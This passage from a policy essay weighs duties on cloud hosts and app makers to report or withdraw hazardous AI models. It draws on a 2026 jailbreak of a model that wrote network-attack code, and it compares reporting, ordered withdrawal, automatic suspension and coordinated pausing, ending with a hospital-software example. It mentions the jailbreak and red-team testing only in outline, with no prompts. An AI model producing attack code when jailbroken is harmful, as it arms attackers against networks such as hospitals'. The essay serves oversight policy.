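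SB 53 lets California enforce large developers' promises to withdraw models, which gives those developers a reason to keep the promises vague. All 12 companies also reserve the right to update their frameworks, so a developer that finds its promise too expensive can replace it with a weaker one before the next hazard appears.

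## Should hosts and app makers have a duty to withdraw a model?

The case for requiring hosts and app makers to report a hazardous model is stronger than the case for requiring them to withdraw it on their own judgment. They can switch off their own service quickly, but they often can't tell how dangerous the model is, and an attacker may be able to reach it through another service. The main exception is open-weight models, because a host may be the only company still able to act.

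### What can they control?

Teichmann proposes allocating duties along the AI supply chain by control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. On those principles, a large cloud service that runs a model, charges for it and employs its own security researchers should have substantial duties, while an app maker with three employees should have far fewer.

Even a large host controls only its own service. If Amazon had stopped offering Fable 5 on its cloud in June, customers could still have reached the model through Google, Microsoft or Anthropic. An app maker usually controls only a single product. When a host or app maker withdraws a model, it stops attackers using that service, but a determined attacker will look for another. Only the developer can withdraw the model from every service at once, which is a good reason to tell the developer about a hazard quickly.

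Once a model's weights are public, the developer can no longer withdraw it. The developer may also have lost interest in the model or gone out of business, so any action may be left to hosts. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that a developer cannot observe incidents involving a model after its weights are released, so reporting duties that fall only on developers miss those incidents. A host that runs the model may see misuse that the developer cannot.

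### What do they know?

A host is sometimes the first to discover a hazard. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak while stress-testing Fable 5, and that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it during a call about something else to White House officials, who encouraged him to contact Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so the same day.

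Few companies could have done that testing. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, the companies that adapt models for particular uses are often smaller and less technically capable than developers. They also see little of the supply chain beyond their own contractual partners, a limit described as an "accountability horizon" in earlier research cited by Cen and colleagues. The software company with the office assistant may not know which other products use the same model, or whether other people have already sent the developer a similar letter.

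These limits make it hard for an app maker to judge how serious a finding is, but it can still check whether the finding is real by resending the researcher's requests to the model. It can also find out who needs to fix the problem. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, treat a model's output as the joint product of the developer and the company that customised it. If the original model is still available, testers can send the same request to both versions. If only the customised version gives a dangerous answer, the customisation is probably the cause. Hacker and Holweg therefore want developers to test the original model in general conditions and customisers to test their version in the setting where people will use it.

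*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that software companies have sometimes shifted responsibility for risks onto their users, which can undermine safety when users have little practical control. A law that made a small app maker decide whether a model threatened national security would have the same flaw.

### Is one repair by the developer enough?

The best argument against duties on hosts and app makers is that a developer can protect everyone with one repair. When Anthropic added a new filter to Fable 5, every customer got it without any app maker having to act. If a thousand companies use a model, a duty on each of them could also produce a thousand reports about the same fault.

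American product law limits duplicate reports by excusing a company from reporting if it knows the regulator already has adequate information. A register of open reports could let app makers check this in minutes. The law also holds some companies responsible for goods they did not make, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission has applied it to Amazon in this way.

Waiting for the developer to act has drawbacks too. An app maker can often act sooner, and it knows which features its customers can do without. The maker of a recipe app, for example, could block the model from writing code and lose almost nothing, while a developer can hardly remove that ability from a general-purpose model because programmers depend on it.

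*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) considers making developers responsible for what app makers do with their models. A developer could be required to vet companies before letting them modify a model, watch for prohibited changes, and report any company that makes them or revoke its access. This would help if an app maker removed the safeguards, but not if the developer ignored a warning from an app maker.

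### Would a duty to withdraw do more harm than good?

Any duty to withdraw models will sometimes take a harmless one offline. Anthropic said that applying the government's standard for Fable 5 to the whole industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments", according to ClearanceJobs' *AI Developer Anthropic Disabled Its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Platforms* (2026). Many experts told journalists that all current models can be jailbroken in some way, so Anthropic would be right if any jailbreak were enough to require withdrawal. The duty should therefore depend on what a jailbreak lets people do. A brief restriction should also require less evidence than a full withdrawal.

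Some lawyers would suspend a model first and check the danger later. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* calls a fast, sweeping suspension "the conservative move" if officials believe that a jailbreak gives foreigners dangerous abilities. Officials may also have known more than they said publicly. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) relays a Semafor report, based on unnamed sources, that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. But the case for suspending first depends on checking the danger soon afterwards, and the controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days.

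A company might also report a competitor's model to get it taken offline. Amazon's motives in June were unclear, since it trains its own models but had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Fortune also cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Because a test result is much easier to check than a motive, the law could require anyone who reports a model to declare their financial interests and hand over the exact requests they used. It could also require someone without a stake to repeat the test before any lasting withdrawal. With these safeguards, reports from rivals would be useful, since rivals have the skill and incentive to look for faults.

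If bad results lead to penalties, companies may stop looking for them. The law can reduce this risk by punishing companies that hide or carelessly overlook a hazard, not those that find and report it. It also has to protect people who report hazards. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues were joking that the company had "snitched" on Anthropic, and people who report their own employer face much more serious risks.

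In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law and AI criticizes the whistleblower protections in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. The protections cover only people who report a violation of federal law, which Bullock calls "a serious defect". Keeping a hazardous model in service may be legal, so an employee who warned the government about one might have no protection. A separate bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would cover warnings about a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody had broken the law.

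Withdrawing a model that is good at finding software flaws also takes it away from defenders. Krikorian, chief technology officer of Firefox's maker, Mozilla, writes in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that a single Firefox release fixed 271 bugs found by Mythos Preview. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), nearly 150 security leaders signed the open letter against the June order, and some experts feared that developers would now remove abilities that defenders rely on. Moussouris argued that defence improves when defenders find the same bugs as attackers and fix them faster.

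One answer is to let approved defenders keep the model, as the government did with Mythos 5 two weeks after its order. A short suspension may also harm defenders less than the number of discoveries would lead one to expect. Only 97 of those 1,596 flaws had a patch by late May, and Krikorian says that the capacity to sort and repair flaws is what is scarce. With almost 1,500 known flaws still unpatched, defenders would have work to do during a few days without new discoveries, though they would lose the model's help with repairs.

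Businesses that depend on a model have less protection, because a real emergency leaves no time for notice. Scientific American warns that if a political order can remove the best models overnight, companies outside the United States may turn to weaker tools, Chinese systems or "work-arounds that are harder to monitor". Narrow orders and fallbacks agreed in advance would reduce the damage but not eliminate it, which is a good reason to restrict one function before withdrawing a whole model.

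### Could governments misuse the power?

Before the June order, the Trump administration had fallen out with Anthropic over a military contract. Anthropic wanted to stop the Pentagon from using its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and David Sacks accused the company of being "woke". But the order may not have been political, since the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan.

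The public cannot settle this question because the government did not publish its evidence. Krikorian says the government even told its own AI testing unit to stop publishing while the order took effect. Before a government can switch off a model, he wants a stated threshold, written reasons, a way to contest the decision and independent checks.

Bullock reaches a similar conclusion without deciding whether the order was justified. He expects more improvised decisions like it unless Congress passes a law. A duty to withdraw models under published conditions could therefore limit officials' discretion as well as companies'.

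The government's unpublished framework for reviewing new models does not meet that standard. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged President Trump to publish the framework.

Officials could also misuse a duty on hosts. If cloud companies had to decide for themselves when to withdraw a model, officials who disliked a developer could privately pressure a few hosts without ever issuing an order that anyone could challenge. Requiring a written order before hosts must withdraw a model would protect both the hosts and the developer.

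### Four designs for a duty

The lightest duty would require hosts and app makers only to pass credible reports to the developer and a regulator. The Institute for Security and Technology says a reporting rule needs a defined threshold, a deadline, a named recipient and rules on confidentiality. The threshold may be the hardest part to write. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, the United States still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. Passing on reports also achieves nothing if the developer and the regulator ignore them.

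Under a second design, companies would report first and withdraw a model only if a regulator ordered it. This would avoid a gap that Bullock found in the Great American AI Act, under which an auditor could find a developer's safeguards inadequate without any clear consequence. But the regulator may be too slow. OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that developers could release a model if government testers missed their deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that this rule would be weakest when the testers were busiest, and suggests a time-limited extension instead. For a model already in use, the equivalent could be a limit on the reported function with a fixed end date.

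Automatic suspension would remove the wait for an official decision and leave officials little chance to play favourites. For example, the law could require hosts to suspend a model if two independent testers got it to produce working attack code in more than half of their attempts. But the rule needs a test that everyone accepts, and the Institute for Security and Technology notes that experts have not agreed on how to evaluate even cyber and biological capabilities. A fixed rule would also suspend the model for a recipe app and an emergency ward alike unless lawmakers wrote exceptions in advance.

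The fourth design, coordinated pausing, applies to developers. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed it in 2023, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) summarises it. When a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models. Other developers learn of the result and pause their own similar models. They investigate the danger, add precautions and resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

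A coordinated pause addresses the problem of marginal risk, because attackers can't switch to a rival's model. It also makes a false alarm far more disruptive. In Anthropic's tests, eight models could write the demonstration code that worried officials about Fable 5, so a pause might have taken all eight offline.

American antitrust law is another obstacle, because courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to restrict output without weighing their benefits. Felstead compares four versions of the scheme:

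- If each developer decides for itself to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk.
- If developers sign a contract to pause together, the risk is considerable.
- If each signs separately with the same outside auditor, they have a better argument that a court should weigh the benefits.
- If a law requires the pause, complying with it does not violate antitrust law.

The legally safest voluntary version may also be the least effective. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies racing to develop advanced AI and finds that when one slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two rival firms. When evenly matched, both pause if their capabilities are only slightly above a safe level, but race if they are far above it. These models suggest that voluntary pauses could fail when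 the danger is greatest, though they are indirect evidence about withdrawals because they concern the speed of development.

Six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and Gan notes that it provides for audits but sets no penalties.

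The table compares the designs. Apart from the basic steps of coordinated pausing, the details are illustrative.

| | Pass on reports | Report, then withdraw on order | Automatic suspension | Coordinated pausing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A credible report of a hazardous capability | A credible report, then an official finding | A test result above a published threshold | A model fails agreed tests |
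| Evidence | A reasonable person could believe the report | The same for a report; for a lasting order, the hazard is more likely than not | Two independent testers get the same result | Results from the agreed evaluators |
| Deadline | One working day | One working day to report, then the date in the order | A few hours after the second result | On notice of the failed test |
| Choice of measure | Left to each company | The regulator picks the mildest measure that would work | Fixed in advance | A pause for the model and similar ones |
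| Appeal | Hardly needed | A hearing, then a court | A quick retest, then a court | Set by the contract or law |
| Protection for good-faith reporters | Confidentiality, and no admission of fault | The same, plus a ban on retaliation | The same, plus a safe harbor for the testers | Separate rules for outsiders, since the scheme relies on chosen evaluators |

The best general rule seems to be that hosts and app makers must withdraw a model when a regulator orders it, provided that the regulator can issue a narrow order within days. This rule lets companies with little expertise report a danger without having to judge it, and it gives the developer someone to appeal to. Automatic suspension makes sense for the few hazards that have a reliable test, and a legally required pause makes sense for a severe hazard that several models share.

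### A hospital software firm gets a report on Monday

Suppose a firm sells software that summarises patients' notes and drafts discharge letters. It rents the model from a developer through a cloud host. On Monday morning a researcher emails the firm to say that, in seven of ten attempts, the software wrote code for breaking into hospital networks. The email includes the exact requests and answers, but nobody has repeated the test and there is no sign of misuse. The table excludes duties under existing law, such as the EU's rules on high-risk systems.

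| Design | By Friday, if nobody has confirmed the result | By Friday, if a second tester confirms it on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Pass on reports | The firm must have sent the email to the developer and the regulator by Tuesday. The software can stay on. | The firm must pass on anything important that it learns. The software can still stay on. |
| Report, then withdraw on order | The firm must have reported by Tuesday and must answer the regulator's questions. The software can stay on. | If the regulator issues an order on Thursday, the firm and the host must block requests for code. Doctors can still use the software for letters. |
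| Automatic suspension | The firm has nothing to suspend, because the rule requires two testers. | The host must suspend the model on Wednesday. Hospitals lose the software unless the law exempts them. |
| Coordinated pausing | The firm has no duty of its own. The evaluators may start testing if the developer tells them about the email. | If the result counts as a failed test, the developer must pause the model, and other developers must pause similar ones. |

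Coordinated pausing could be hardest for the firm. It could normally switch to another developer's model, but the best alternatives might be offline too. It would then need an older model that could not write the attack code, or hospital staff would have to write the letters themselves.

The most sensible step on Monday afternoon is to block the software from writing code, but none of the four designs requires it. No doctor needs code in a discharge letter, so the firm would lose almost nothing even if the researcher turned out to be wrong. Lawmakers could add a duty to take precautions that barely affect a product while the developer and the regulator investigate. Blocking code would not stop an attacker from using another product that runs on the same model, so the firm would still have to pass on the email.

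On Tuesday the firm can send the researcher's requests to the original model through the host. If the original model also writes the attack code, the developer has to repair the model for everyone. If it consistently refuses and only the hospital software complies, the firm's own changes have probably weakened the safeguards. The firm is then best placed to repair the fault and should suspend the affected function, or the whole product if necessary, without waiting for an order.
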